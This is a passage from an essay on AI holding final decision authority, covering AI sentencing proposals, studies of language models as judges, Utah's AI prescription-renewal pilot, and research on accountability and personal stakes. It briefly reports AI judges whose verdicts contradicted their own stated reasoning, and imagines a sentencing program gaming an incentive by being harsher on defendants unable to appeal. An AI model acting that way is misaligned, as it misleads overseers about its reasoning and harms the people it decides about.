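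The 300 is the difference between two totals, which may count different people. If the judges and the program never made a mistake in the same case, switching to the program would spare 800 people and wrong 500 others whom a judge would have sentenced correctly. Those 500 could fairly complain about the switch, but without it, the other 800 could make the same complaint about the judges.

Anyone who thinks sentencing must stay with humans has to explain why those 300 people should serve the extra time. The best answer begins with the point that if every defendant is owed a human decision, switching to the program takes something from all 10,000 of them, including those it sentences correctly. It then adds that societies often accept serious harm to protect a right. If the police could search any home without a warrant, they would catch some murderers before they killed again. Most democracies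 still don't allow this, and few people think the extra deaths refute the rule. On this answer, the right to a human judge is the same kind of right.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because most people want the police to stay out of their homes, whereas many defendants might prefer the program's 5% risk of two extra years to a judge's 8%. An argument from respect, like Susienka's, gives little reason to stop them from choosing the program. Someone who defends human judges for the community's sake, as believers in role-reversibility do, could still refuse them that choice, but then 300 people would serve extra years so that other citizens could govern themselves.

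The size of the gap should matter too. Hardly anyone would replace human judges with a program that made only one fewer mistake in 10,000 cases. But if the judges made 800 mistakes and the program made one, hardly anyone could tell the other 799 people that the judges had to stay. So the claim that humans must decide is most plausible when it gives human judgment some but not unlimited weight. Its defenders then need to say roughly how many extra wrong sentences they would accept to keep human judges.

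### Language models as judges

These sums are useful only if we can recognize a wrong sentence, and experiments with language models show how difficult that is. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy didn't, whereas the human judges had responded to sympathy. Prompting the model to decide more like a judge had little success.

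If a judge's job is to apply precedent, GPT-4o did it better than the human judges. Posner and Saran leave open whether that made it a better judge or a worse one. Students in the earlier experiment made decisions that closely resembled GPT-4o's, although most people would say they weren't qualified to be judges.

The question is easier to settle when the law is technical. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a series of experiments by Posner and his collaborators. A later experiment, with a newer GPT model, involved a technical issue of jurisdiction and counted failure to follow the law as an error. The model made no errors, while the judges made some even when the law gave them a clear rule instead of a looser standard.

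Baseball has a similar puzzle over what counts as an error. Human umpires get about 8% of ball and strike calls wrong, according to Hasday, and even opponents of robot umpires admit that the machines are more accurate. But the strike zone in the rulebook is three-dimensional, and when a pitch barely clips the front of its bottom edge or the back of its top edge, human umpires usually call it a ball. The rule arguably makes it a strike, so a machine that followed the rulebook exactly would apply the rule more accurately but call strikes on some pitches that players and fans expect to be balls. One system that the minor leagues tried keeps a human umpire but lets teams challenge a few calls, and the machine's ruling on those is final.

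Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured something different, which is how much an advocate's skill affects the result. They took 15 real appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 set-ups of various models then acted as judges. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so if only the merits mattered, each advocate should have won about half the time. For any two advocates, the measure of persuadability is

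|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their numbers of wins against each other in *n* contests. It equals 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one of them always wins.

Stronger advocates typically won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on which AI model was judging. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% to over 90% of the time. The large commercial models were among the harder to sway, with stronger advocates winning about 60% to 63% of their contests. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* (2026), Suttle says we cannot treat AI models as objective analysts of law or facts.

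No single decision in this study counts as an error, because the cases had no agreed answers. But some advocates won too often overall, which suggests a problem. There may be a legitimate reason for this, since a good advocate can win by finding a point that her opponent missed, and a judge ought to listen to it. However, the gap stayed much the same when the researchers gave all the advocates the arguments from the real case, so finding the right points can't have been the whole explanation. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a judge decides well either, because a judge that picked winners at random would score about zero.

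The main experiment also had no human judges to compare against, so the charge of being "too persuadable" is hard to assess. Clients pay a great deal for good lawyers, presumably because they think human judges can be swayed too.

The result still raises a difficulty for Volokh's proposal. His program would write its own arguments for each side, so it wouldn't matter which party had the better lawyer. But if the program were better at arguing for long prison sentences than for short ones, that difference would decide the case.

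GPT-4o's indifference to sympathy may not extend to other settings either. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models make 432,000 decisions as jurors of various political views in controversial American criminal cases. Emotional appeals by the defendant could backfire, and the politics assigned to a juror strongly affected the severity of the verdict. Wu measured changes in severity and had no list of correct verdicts, so the results don't show how often the models were wrong.

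### Whether the process is the point

The Canadian law professor Ian Kerr thought that comparing results misses the purpose of judging. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* quotes him as saying, "The process is the point of the exercise." He had made the argument in a 2014 paper with Carissima Mathen, which Volokh quotes at length. Drawing on Wittgenstein, they argue that people learn to follow a rule by growing up in a community that applies it and treats it as binding, not just by studying it. An AI has had no childhood, so they find it hard to imagine one as a true participant in following rules.

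Volokh answers by imagining two programs. Judge Hal applies legal rules that its programmers gave it. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against earlier cases. If the blind panel finds Robby's opinions more faithful to the law than Hal's, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal just because it follows rules.

Some activities, such as running a marathon, exist for the sake of the process. Sentencing is different because the robber needs the right sentence, while a runner has no need to be at the finish line. The robber also needs a chance to speak and to hear reasons, and Kerr is right that a correct number on a screen would give him neither. But a court could provide both and still let a program decide the sentence. Kerr's objection holds only if some part of the process can come only from a human and is important enough to justify 300 wrong sentences.

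An AI judge might be unable to recognize its own past mistakes. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that an algorithm could have produced *Dred Scott*, the 1857 ruling that Black Americans could not be citizens, but would not have known decades later that it was wrong. Volokh would rerun the contest every three years, so a panel with newer values could choose a different program. Someone outside the program would have to notice the injustice first, as with retraining. But that is often true of human judges too, since it took a civil war and a constitutional amendment to undo *Dred Scott*.

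### Correct predictions and legal reasons

Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies directly to Volokh in arguing that a valid decision must rest on the right reasons. He imagines a "syntax monster" that can predict every word a human judge would write, using only the patterns of words in other texts. The monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The only true answer is that certain words tend to follow certain other words, which isn't the right kind of answer. A human judge might give Tom a bad reason, but it would at least be an attempt to justify the order.

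Ebrahimi Afrouzi says it wouldn't help if the monster also printed a flawless opinion, because the reasons in the opinion would have played no part in the decision. They would be no better than a justification an onlooker thought of afterwards. He has no similar objection to a monster that replaces an economist, because market forecasts don't need to justify anything.

Volokh accepts that his program's opinions might not describe how it reached its results, and he says the same of human judges, who often react first and find reasons later. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that we can only suspect this of a human judge but can be certain of it with AI. That is less clear now that many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, since the answer may depend on that reasoning. But Suttle and Lillis provide some evidence for his view, having noticed that their AI judges occasionally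 named a winner who didn't fit the reasoning they had just written.

His best point is about cases with no single right answer beforehand. If four years and six years are both defensible, six may become the right sentence only because someone with authority weighed the reasons and settled on it. Predicting her decision can't replace this, just as a pollster who predicts an election perfectly hasn't elected anyone. The point also casts doubt on the invented error rates, because if a panel of senior judges would split over a sentence, it may be meaningless to call the program's answer wrong.

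But Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument also counts against decisions that seem harmless. In many countries judges already copy payment orders from software, and he thinks lawyers should object to these orders on their clients' behalf. Yet it is hard to see what a client who plainly owes the money has lost.

A human judge could supply the missing reasons by considering every case afresh, but Ebrahimi Afrouzi points out that this would make the program redundant. He also suspects that an overworked judge might not do so, because she would be tempted to approve whatever the program had written.

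## The view that oversight, liability and insurance can replace personal stakes

Under the reliability view, a program may hold final authority only if it is adequately checked. With human professionals, much of the checking comes from their own stakes. If a surgeon amputates the wrong leg, the patient can sue her and the medical board can take away her license, so she has good reasons to be careful. She will probably never repeat the mistake. Her insurer pays for an artificial leg, and she has to explain to the patient in person what happened.

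A doctor's personal stakes deter carelessness, help her learn and give the patient someone who answers for an error, while her insurer makes sure the patient is compensated. A machine has no license or reputation to lose, but these functions don't all have to fall to one person. People trust their lives to elevators, which have no personal stakes, because inspectors can close an elevator and injured passengers can sue its owner. On this view, institutions could provide the same safeguards for a sentencing program.

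### Dividing up the work

A program doesn't skip pages of a file to get home sooner, so it needs no deterrent against that. But the people who build and run it might be careless, for example by rushing a release or ignoring a warning. Liability gives them a reason not to be, and a company that pays for every injury may respond to that incentive more steadily than a tired surgeon does.

But liability deters only the harms that somebody sues over. If a robber gets out early and shoots someone, the company that made the sentencing program might have to pay millions, whereas a robber who spends two extra years in prison may never learn that his sentence was too long, and so never sue. A company liable for both errors would therefore have a reason to make sentences longer. Judges are immune from such lawsuits and so don't feel this pressure, though those who have to win elections may feel something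 like it. Giving the company the same immunity would remove the pressure, but it would also remove the deterrent.

A regulator could also license the program and revoke the license if the program performed badly. Striking off a bad surgeon removes one surgeon from a hospital, but withdrawing a program that passes every sentence in the state would halt sentencing unless enough judges were still in practice to take over. The company would know this, so the threat of losing its license would weaken as more courts used the program.

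Monitoring is good at finding mistakes that a decision-maker would never hear about. A court could spend years tracking everyone the program sentenced and retrain it on the results. The company that sells the program shouldn't decide what counts as a mistake, though. Appeals help because they let a defendant point out an error that nobody was looking for. They help less if the defendant can't afford a lawyer or find out how the program reached its result.

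Insurance compensates victims better than personal stakes do. A surgeon who had to pay for a patient's lifetime of care from her savings would soon run out of money, which is one reason doctors buy insurance even though it reduces their financial stake in being careful. New Zealand compensates people injured by medical treatment regardless of who was at fault. Neither insurance nor a judge's remorse can give the robber back two years of his life.

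The surgeon's conversation with her patient is the hardest thing to replace. If a surgical robot had removed the leg, the hospital could appoint an officer to answer for it and give her the power to withdraw the robot. She could apologize, explain how the hospital tested it and arrange compensation. But she didn't choose which leg to remove, so she couldn't give the patient her reasons for the choice, as the surgeon could.

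### Too many people to answer

The officer would at least not be the only person responsible. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that when AI does harm, many people are responsible, so there is no responsibility gap. He is concerned with answerability rather than blame. On his account, someone is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind, even if she did nothing wrong.

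Kiener's main example is Williams's lorry driver, who killed a child through no fault of his own. Drivers have an obligation to avoid hitting people. If this driver told the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would be treating them with contempt. He owes them an acknowledgment of his part in it and an assurance that he took care. Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on still applies afterwards. A father who can't take his children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologize. Similarly, a driver who failed to avoid a child still has a reason to do the next best thing for the family.

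Kiener then turns to self-driving vehicles. Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear. Dan, who owns the car, buys tires that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One day the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tires would have caused the crash alone. Kiener thinks Carol and Dan must both answer for the whole crash, because each person's responsibility doesn't shrink when more people share it. Someone who contributed less may have a weaker duty to answer, but she still has one. She has no duty only if she contributed nothing, for example if she designed a faulty backup system that never switched on.

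This is a good reply to Matthias, because a lack of foresight and control may excuse people from blame without excusing them from having to explain what they did. But with a long chain of engineers, testers and regulators, dozens of strangers would owe a grieving family explanations. Kiener accepts that having so many people answerable is hard to manage in practice. A named officer could help by collecting the explanations and passing them on.

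But each of these people can answer only for her own part. Carol can tell the family how she tested her software. If the robber asks why he got six years instead of four, a full account of everyone's testing wouldn't give him the reasons for his sentence. Kiener says an answer needn't be detailed, and the lorry driver might say only that he did his best and failed. This seems right for an accident, but a court sends someone to prison on purpose, so it owes him more than an assurance that everybody was careful.

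### Control before the harm

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, also deny that responsibility gaps exist. A gap would require a case in which blame was fitting but no human could be blamed. They think that in the cases other philosophers have offered, either the harm was an accident, so blame isn't fitting, or somebody is indirectly to blame, like a driver who was too drunk to control her car but was sober when she started drinking. By the same reasoning, a company that releases a program without testing it can't excuse itself by saying that it couldn't control what the program did.

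Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that we worry about "control gaps" instead. An agent has moral control if it can recognize moral reasons and act on them. There is a control gap when an agent has the power to cause things but lacks the moral control it ought to have or at least imitate. The gap exists before a machine has hurt anyone, and they argue for a duty to narrow it until the remaining risk is morally acceptable. They list four ways to do so: turning the machine into a moral agent, giving people meaningful control over it, engineering it to be safe, and what they call social control.

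Acting before the harm makes sense for irreversible decisions, since knowing whom to blame doesn't help a man who has been executed. The proposal also fits the reliability view, because a well-engineered machine could in principle close the gap without a human approving its decisions. But "acceptable" risks still hurt people occasionally. A patient harmed by a system that everyone had made as safe as they should have might have nobody to blame but would still want someone to explain what happened, and Kiener's account covers this case better.

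### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has tried to combine most of these substitutes, though for a fairly modest kind of decision. The company Doctronic built an AI system that renews prescriptions for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. State and federal laws technically don't allow this, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signaled that it didn't plan to intervene. The state and the company signed their agreement in October 2025 and launched the pilot in January 2026.

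A patient proves his identity and photographs his pill bottle. The system checks a national prescription database and asks him about side effects, other medicines and changes in his health. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It is not allowed to prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three stages of human review. For the first 250 patients, doctors check every prescription renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000, renewals go out immediately and doctors check them all afterwards. After that, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The AI system therefore gains final authority over renewals at the second stage, although a pharmacist can refer a worrying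 one to a doctor.

The original list had 192 drugs, so the first 250 patients would have averaged little more than one per drug. Utah has since tightened the rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of drugs now moves to the second stage separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval.

The pilot excludes controlled substances and injections. Medical Economics (2026) reported that it also excluded pain medications, but the list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and several other non-opioid painkillers. It also includes blood thinners and antidepressants, which could do serious harm if renewed wrongly. The office later removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache pills.

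Seven months into the partnership, doctors were still approving every renewal in advance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The system had therefore not yet held final authority, although press reports often described it as prescribing on its own.

### What the results show

In the first five months, the system recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors who reviewed the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information, such as lab results, about the rest. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases and usually thought the renewal was fine, so at least one doctor accepted 97% of the recommended renewals. Reviewers thought 31% of the requests passed to a doctor hadn't needed to be.

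These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. In newer pilots that let AI diagnose and treat a few conditions, Utah requires the AI to agree with doctors at least 95% of the time before doctors can stop approving prescriptions in advance. Doctronic's system would meet that standard only if a second doctor's approval counted. The company has cited a much higher figure, 99.2%, but it comes from its own study of 500 urgent-care visits and measures how often treatment plans matched, not how well the system renews prescriptions.

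Agreement with doctors also doesn't show whether patients did well. About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

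The system can do harm by refusing renewals as well as granting them. A patient who waits a week for a doctor may stop taking his blood pressure pills. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more requests. But in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state office calls extra caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

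### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that nobody had consulted them before it started and argued that licensed practitioners should oversee refills. Renewing a prescription can mean adjusting a dose or noticing that a drug has stopped working, and board members were uneasy that the company renewed prescriptions without seeing the patient. The board's chair, Alan Smith, had said in March that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

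The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it was already operating safely because a doctor checked every renewal. That is a fair reason not to suspend the first stage, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later stages, when a doctor would check a renewal only after the patient had the pills, or not at all. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen objects to this gradual withdrawal of doctors. Once doctors check only a 10% sample of renewals, they can expect to see about a tenth of the wrong ones, and the rest will be found only if a patient or pharmacist notices.

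Utah has since set up a working group with the board and brought in outside evaluators, as Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. It has also expanded the program with three pilots announced in October 2026, one of which will let patients seek prescription treatment for acne from an AI system, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

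### Who pays and who answers in Utah

Patients keep their right to sue. Utah says it requires companies in its prescribing pilots to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that Doctronic has an insurance policy that holds its system to the same legal standards as a doctor. Self-insurance would protect patients poorly if the company had little money, since one serious error repeated across many patients could bankrupt it.

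An insurance policy pays only if someone is liable, and it is unclear whether the company is. The law professor Michelle Mello told Marketplace that courts haven't worked out whether the company has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because nobody has asked them to (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026). In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Mello also found the contract unclear about the company's accountability for injuries.

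Every renewal carries the name of a licensed doctor, whom the state describes as an accountable practitioner. But under the agreement, the licensing authority won't enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against a doctor who is only the named prescriber and never deals with the patient. An injured patient could still sue the doctor, but the doctor wouldn't risk her license and may know nothing about the case except that her name was on it.

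The state can still impose a different sanction by ending the pilot at any time and for any reason. This threat is believable because Utah's doctors still know how to renew prescriptions. The officials who allowed the experiment have less to fear, because Doctronic has agreed to cover any claims against them arising from its work.

Oversight, liability and insurance may well be enough for prescription renewals. A man whose blood pressure pills arrive on time rarely wonders whether anyone cared about his case. But if a wrong renewal causes a stroke, his family will want more than the name of a doctor who never saw his file.

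### Machines with something to lose

So far the stakes have all belonged to people around the machine. One could also try giving the machine stakes of its own.

The law might start to give AI a personal stake by letting it own property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. Their aim is to prevent conflict, not to qualify AI systems to serve as judges. They fear that humans and a powerful AI with different goals would each have a reason to attack first, and they think profitable trade would give both sides a reason not to. But an AI that can own property can also lose it, so a court could fine it for a careless decision.

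An AI judge that owned property would have something to lose, as long as it had goals that money could serve. It would be answerable in a limited way, since a victim could sue it and collect damages, though he might doubt that its apology meant anything. The judge and a robber it sentenced still could not trade places, because the robber can be imprisoned while the program can only lose money. Paying damages would not necessarily change the program. A judge with a use for money could also be bribed.

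A deposit is a simpler version. Suppose a program earns $100 for each sentence it passes and forfeits $10,000 whenever an appeal court overturns one. It profits on average only if the chance of being overturned is below 1%, which gives it a reason to refer harder cases to a human, but also to be harsher on defendants who can't afford to appeal. If the money belongs to the company, the deposit is liability paid in advance, so the money will be there when a victim needs it. If it belongs to the program, the designers could get the same behavior without a deposit by penalizing overturned sentences during training.

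In *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed robots with soft bodies full of sensors that would have to keep themselves in working order. Living things must similarly keep their temperature, energy and other conditions within limits or die, and Man and Damasio think that feelings tell an animal how well it is doing this. Such a robot might come to have something like feelings, and so to care about what it does.

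If Man and Damasio are right, the robot would have something at stake, because things could go badly for it. But it would care about its own body, which the robber's sentence doesn't affect. Designers would have to connect the two, perhaps by making the robot feel worse when it learned that a sentence was unjust. Man and Damasio suggest linking a robot's feelings to those of others. Its decisions might then change it in something like the way they change a conscientious judge, which neither property nor a deposit could achieve. But it might also sentence everyone leniently to spare itself distress.

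Copying is a problem for all these proposals. A human judge has one life and one career. If a program runs in 10,000 courtrooms, deleting the copy that sentenced the robber leaves 9,999 others, and the operator can quickly restore the deleted one from a backup. It is hard to say what the program has lost, since the restored copy could carry on exactly where the old one stopped. One might reply that the deleted copy has still lost everything, just as a woman about to be shot would take little comfort in having an identical twin, but twins, unlike a program and its restored copy, have separate lives and memories.

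A vulnerable body does only a little to give a robot a personal stake, because engineers could load the same software into a new body. If they forbade backups, a destroyed robot would be gone for good and its fear of breaking would be reasonable, but the courts would lose everything a robot had learned each time one broke.

Even if engineers solved these problems, they would mostly have given the machine something to lose, and we already forbid judges to have a personal stake in their cases. The robber might feel no better about being judged by a machine that feared losing its battery.

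### What the substitutes leave undone

People who want human judges will still object even if all the substitutes work as intended, with the company fearing lawsuits, outside monitors catching mistakes, the insurer paying promptly, and an officer with real power apologizing. They will say that the robber has not been judged by an equal, and that nobody has considered his life and concluded that he should lose six years of it. The officer's apology does something for a man who was wrongly sentenced, but it doesn't reach a man whose sentence was correct, because he has no injury to report.

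Critics of this view can add that every substitute for personal stakes depends on a working court or regulator. Lawsuits won't deter a general who takes over the country with an automated army, because he will control the courts. No insurer can compensate citizens for losing their democracy. Liability is therefore much better suited to decisions about prescriptions, or even prison sentences, than to decisions about who controls the institutions that enforce it.

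The best defense of these substitutes is that many human institutions already work this way, as Vallor and Vierkant observed. A government minister answers to parliament for decisions by officials she has never met. When an insurance company rejects a claim, the employee who tells the claimant didn't write the rules, and whoever wrote them has never heard of the claimant. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare autonomous machines with corporations and states for a related reason, since an organization can make a decision that none of its members directly supports. Anyone who rejects the Utah system because no particular person decided would also have to reject much of modern government.

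Few people enjoy dealing with insurance companies, so resembling them is a poor defense of a new practice. Bureaucracies also have clerks, who may have no authority over a file but can notice that something absurd is happening and tell someone. In the last stage of Utah's pilot, at least 90% of prescription renewals would go through without a doctor seeing them. The pharmacist would then be the nearest equivalent to a clerk, since he can call a doctor before handing over the pills. A sentencing program would need someone in a similar position, because a prison can't send a robber back to court if his six-year sentence looks wrong.

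## Whether people decide better when they bear the consequences

Anyone who looks for a substitute for personal stakes assumes that the stakes improved decisions. Sometimes they clearly do. A pilot who will die if the plane runs out of fuel has an excellent reason to check the gauge. But a fuel gauge is easy to read, while many high-stakes decisions are hard even for people who are trying their best.

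### Large payments and reasoning errors

Economists used to tell psychologists that people make mistakes in experiments because nothing depends on their answers. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this on 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Only the student gained from a right answer, so the experiment measures the effect of exposure to the consequences. In some sessions, chosen at random, a right answer could earn 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30). In the others, it could earn 13,000 shillings, more than the typical participant's monthly income.

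One question was about a breast cancer test. One woman in 100 has cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? Out of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer will test positive, but so will about 95 of the 990 without it. The answer is therefore 8 in 103, or about 8%. Only about one in nine answers to questions in this form came close, and most were far too high. Other students solved a logic puzzle with cards, made estimates after seeing an irrelevant number, or answered trick questions like the one about a bat and a ball that together cost 110 shillings.

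The students took about 40% longer over their answers when the large bonus was available, so they evidently believed in it and tried harder. But their performance clearly improved only on the trick questions, where the share of right answers rose from 38% to about 48%. On the other tasks, the difference between the two bonuses was too small to distinguish from chance. Even with a month's income at stake, students got between 40% and 90% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and graduate-level students to predict the results, and on average they expected the large bonus to improve performance by about a quarter.

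Extra effort helps with trick questions because anyone can check the tempting wrong answer and reject it. The cancer question requires a way of thinking that most people don't have and don't acquire by spending longer on the question. A judge who estimates how likely a robber is to reoffend faces a problem much more like the cancer question.

An important limit of the experiment is that the students worked alone for a few minutes. Someone at home with a month's income riding on a question would call a friend who knew some statistics. Over a career, bearing the consequences might also lead people to learn methods they otherwise wouldn't. So the results count against the idea that people reason better on the spot when they suddenly have a lot to lose, but they provide little evidence on whether such people prepare better.

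### Legislators with draft-age sons

Bearing the consequences can change what people want as well as how hard they think. *No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2023) studied votes on conscription in the US Congress between 1917 and 1974. Having a draft-age son exposed a legislator to the consequences of these votes, while having a daughter of the same age mostly didn't, although she might have had a husband who could be drafted. Since a child's sex is a matter of chance, the two groups of legislators should otherwise have voted alike.

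On average, legislators supported conscription in 58% of the votes. Having a draft-age son reduced support by 7 to 11 percentage points but did not affect votes unrelated to the draft. McGuirk and colleagues also followed individual legislators over time. A legislator was about 12 points more likely to vote for conscription one year after his youngest son became too old to serve than one year before.

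Because support recovered quickly once a father's own son was safe, McGuirk and colleagues conclude that self-interest explains the votes better than learning does. A father who had come to understand what the draft did to families, perhaps by reading about the war or talking to soldiers, should have kept his doubts.

It is much harder to say whether the exposed legislators voted *better*. McGuirk and colleagues argue that leaders are too willing to fight when other people bear the consequences. They estimate that if every legislator had been exposed, 30 of the 88 votes that favoured conscription would have gone the other way, including one in 1970 on a proposal that would effectively have ended the draft during the Vietnam War. Many people would call that an improvement, but the data also include an August 1941 vote on keeping drafted soldiers in the army for longer. The House passed that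 measure by 203 votes to 202, four months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. If one more congressman had had a draft-age son, it might have failed, and much of the army might have been sent home.

The sons made their fathers give more weight to the interests of conscripts, but not to those of the people the conscripts might protect. In general, bearing the consequences improves a decision only if the decider's own risk resembles the risks she would otherwise neglect.

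The study is also relevant to automated armies, even those in which people keep final authority. A war fought by drones would put no legislator's son in danger, so legislators would lose whatever caution that danger had produced.

### Having to justify a decision

Judges are supposed to have no personal stake in their cases, so evidence about accountability is more relevant to them. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research on people who expect to justify their decisions to others. It finds that accountability sometimes reduces bias, sometimes has no effect and sometimes makes bias worse.

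People tend to think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that is well informed, wants an accurate answer, cares about how they reached it and has a legitimate reason to ask. It also matters that they don't know what the audience thinks, because if they do, they can agree with it instead of thinking for themselves. If they have already committed themselves to a decision, having to justify it mostly prompts them to find arguments for it.

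Careful thinking can also make judgments worse. In a 1989 experiment by Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people predicted a student's grades from a mix of useful information, such as how many hours he studied, and irrelevant details. The irrelevant details made their predictions less extreme than the useful information justified, and the effect was stronger among participants who expected to explain their predictions. They were conscientiously using everything they had been given. A judge who knows that the robber's lawyer will read her reasons may likewise comment on every fact presented to her, including those she should ignore.

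Later work outside the usual student samples also suggests that accountability doesn't always improve decisions. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) reports a simulated meeting with advertising agency staff. Accountability didn't always lead them to emphasize the most accurate information, and it could make them emphasize whatever was socially acceptable to the people they felt they answered to. Hall (2015) lists studies that link accountability to squandered resources, flawed performance reviews and more stereotyping of older people. After American intelligence failures before the September 11 attacks and over Iraq's weapons, many people demanded more accountability for analysts. A chapter in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) warned that accountability "is no panacea" and recommended careful field trials before anyone relied on it.

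Courts offer a rough test, because many American judges answer to both appeal courts and voters. Review by an appeal court fits Lerner and Tetlock's favourable conditions quite well. The judge knows from the start that the court may review her decision, she often can't predict which appeal judges will hear the case, and they are experts who will read her reasons. Elections fit the conditions badly, because voters rarely read judgments and a judge can guess that they will punish leniency more than severity. Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman found in 2013 that judges in Washington State gave sentences about 10% longer at the end of their electoral cycle than at the beginning, a difference that would have added several months to the robber's sentence in the sentencing case.

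This suggests that it's probably worth having human judges answer to informed reviewers, but that having them answer to a crowd whose views they know may be worse than having them answer to no one. A program wouldn't flatter its reviewers out of fear, but its makers could still train it to please whoever renews the contract.

### Learning from a bad outcome

Some people want decision-makers to have a stake in the outcome because they think a person whom the result can change will decide better next time. Doctors are a good test case because they often learn what happened to their patients.

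In a 2006 study, Niteesh Choudhry and colleagues examined how Canadian doctors prescribed warfarin, a drug that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but can cause serious bleeding. They compared each doctor's prescribing before and after one of the doctor's patients had a bad outcome. This tests whether doctors can be changed by what happens to their patients, though the researchers could observe only what the doctors prescribed, not what they felt. After a patient on warfarin had a major bleed, the odds that the doctor would prescribe it to later patients fell by about a fifth. After a patient who was not taking warfarin had a stroke, the doctors' prescribing didn't detectably change.

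One bleed adds almost nothing to what large trials have already shown about warfarin, so a doctor learning from the evidence should barely have reacted to it. Doctors also drew very different lessons from bleeds and strokes. A bleed looks like something the doctor caused, while a stroke looks like something that happened to the patient, even if warfarin would have prevented it. Feeling responsible evidently changes how people decide, but it may push them towards whatever they are least likely to blame themselves for. For the patients who went without warfarin and then had strokes, the doctor's sense of responsibility contributed to the harm.

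The doctors had too few cases to learn from, and a conscientious doctor would also read the trials. But then it is the reading that improves her decisions. Remorse might still prompt her to read, and the study can't rule that out.

### Human drivers and driverless cars

Drivers have a very high stake in their own decisions, because a bad one can kill them. Waymo's driverless cars have no such stake. If people drove safely mainly because they feared for their lives, we might expect Waymo's cars to be dangerous.

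Waymo's driverless cars seem to crash much less than people do. The latest large peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Its main results, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, were 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have caused, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes. Waymo's own figures, which cover 271 million miles through June 2026, show 82% fewer injury-causing crashes, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

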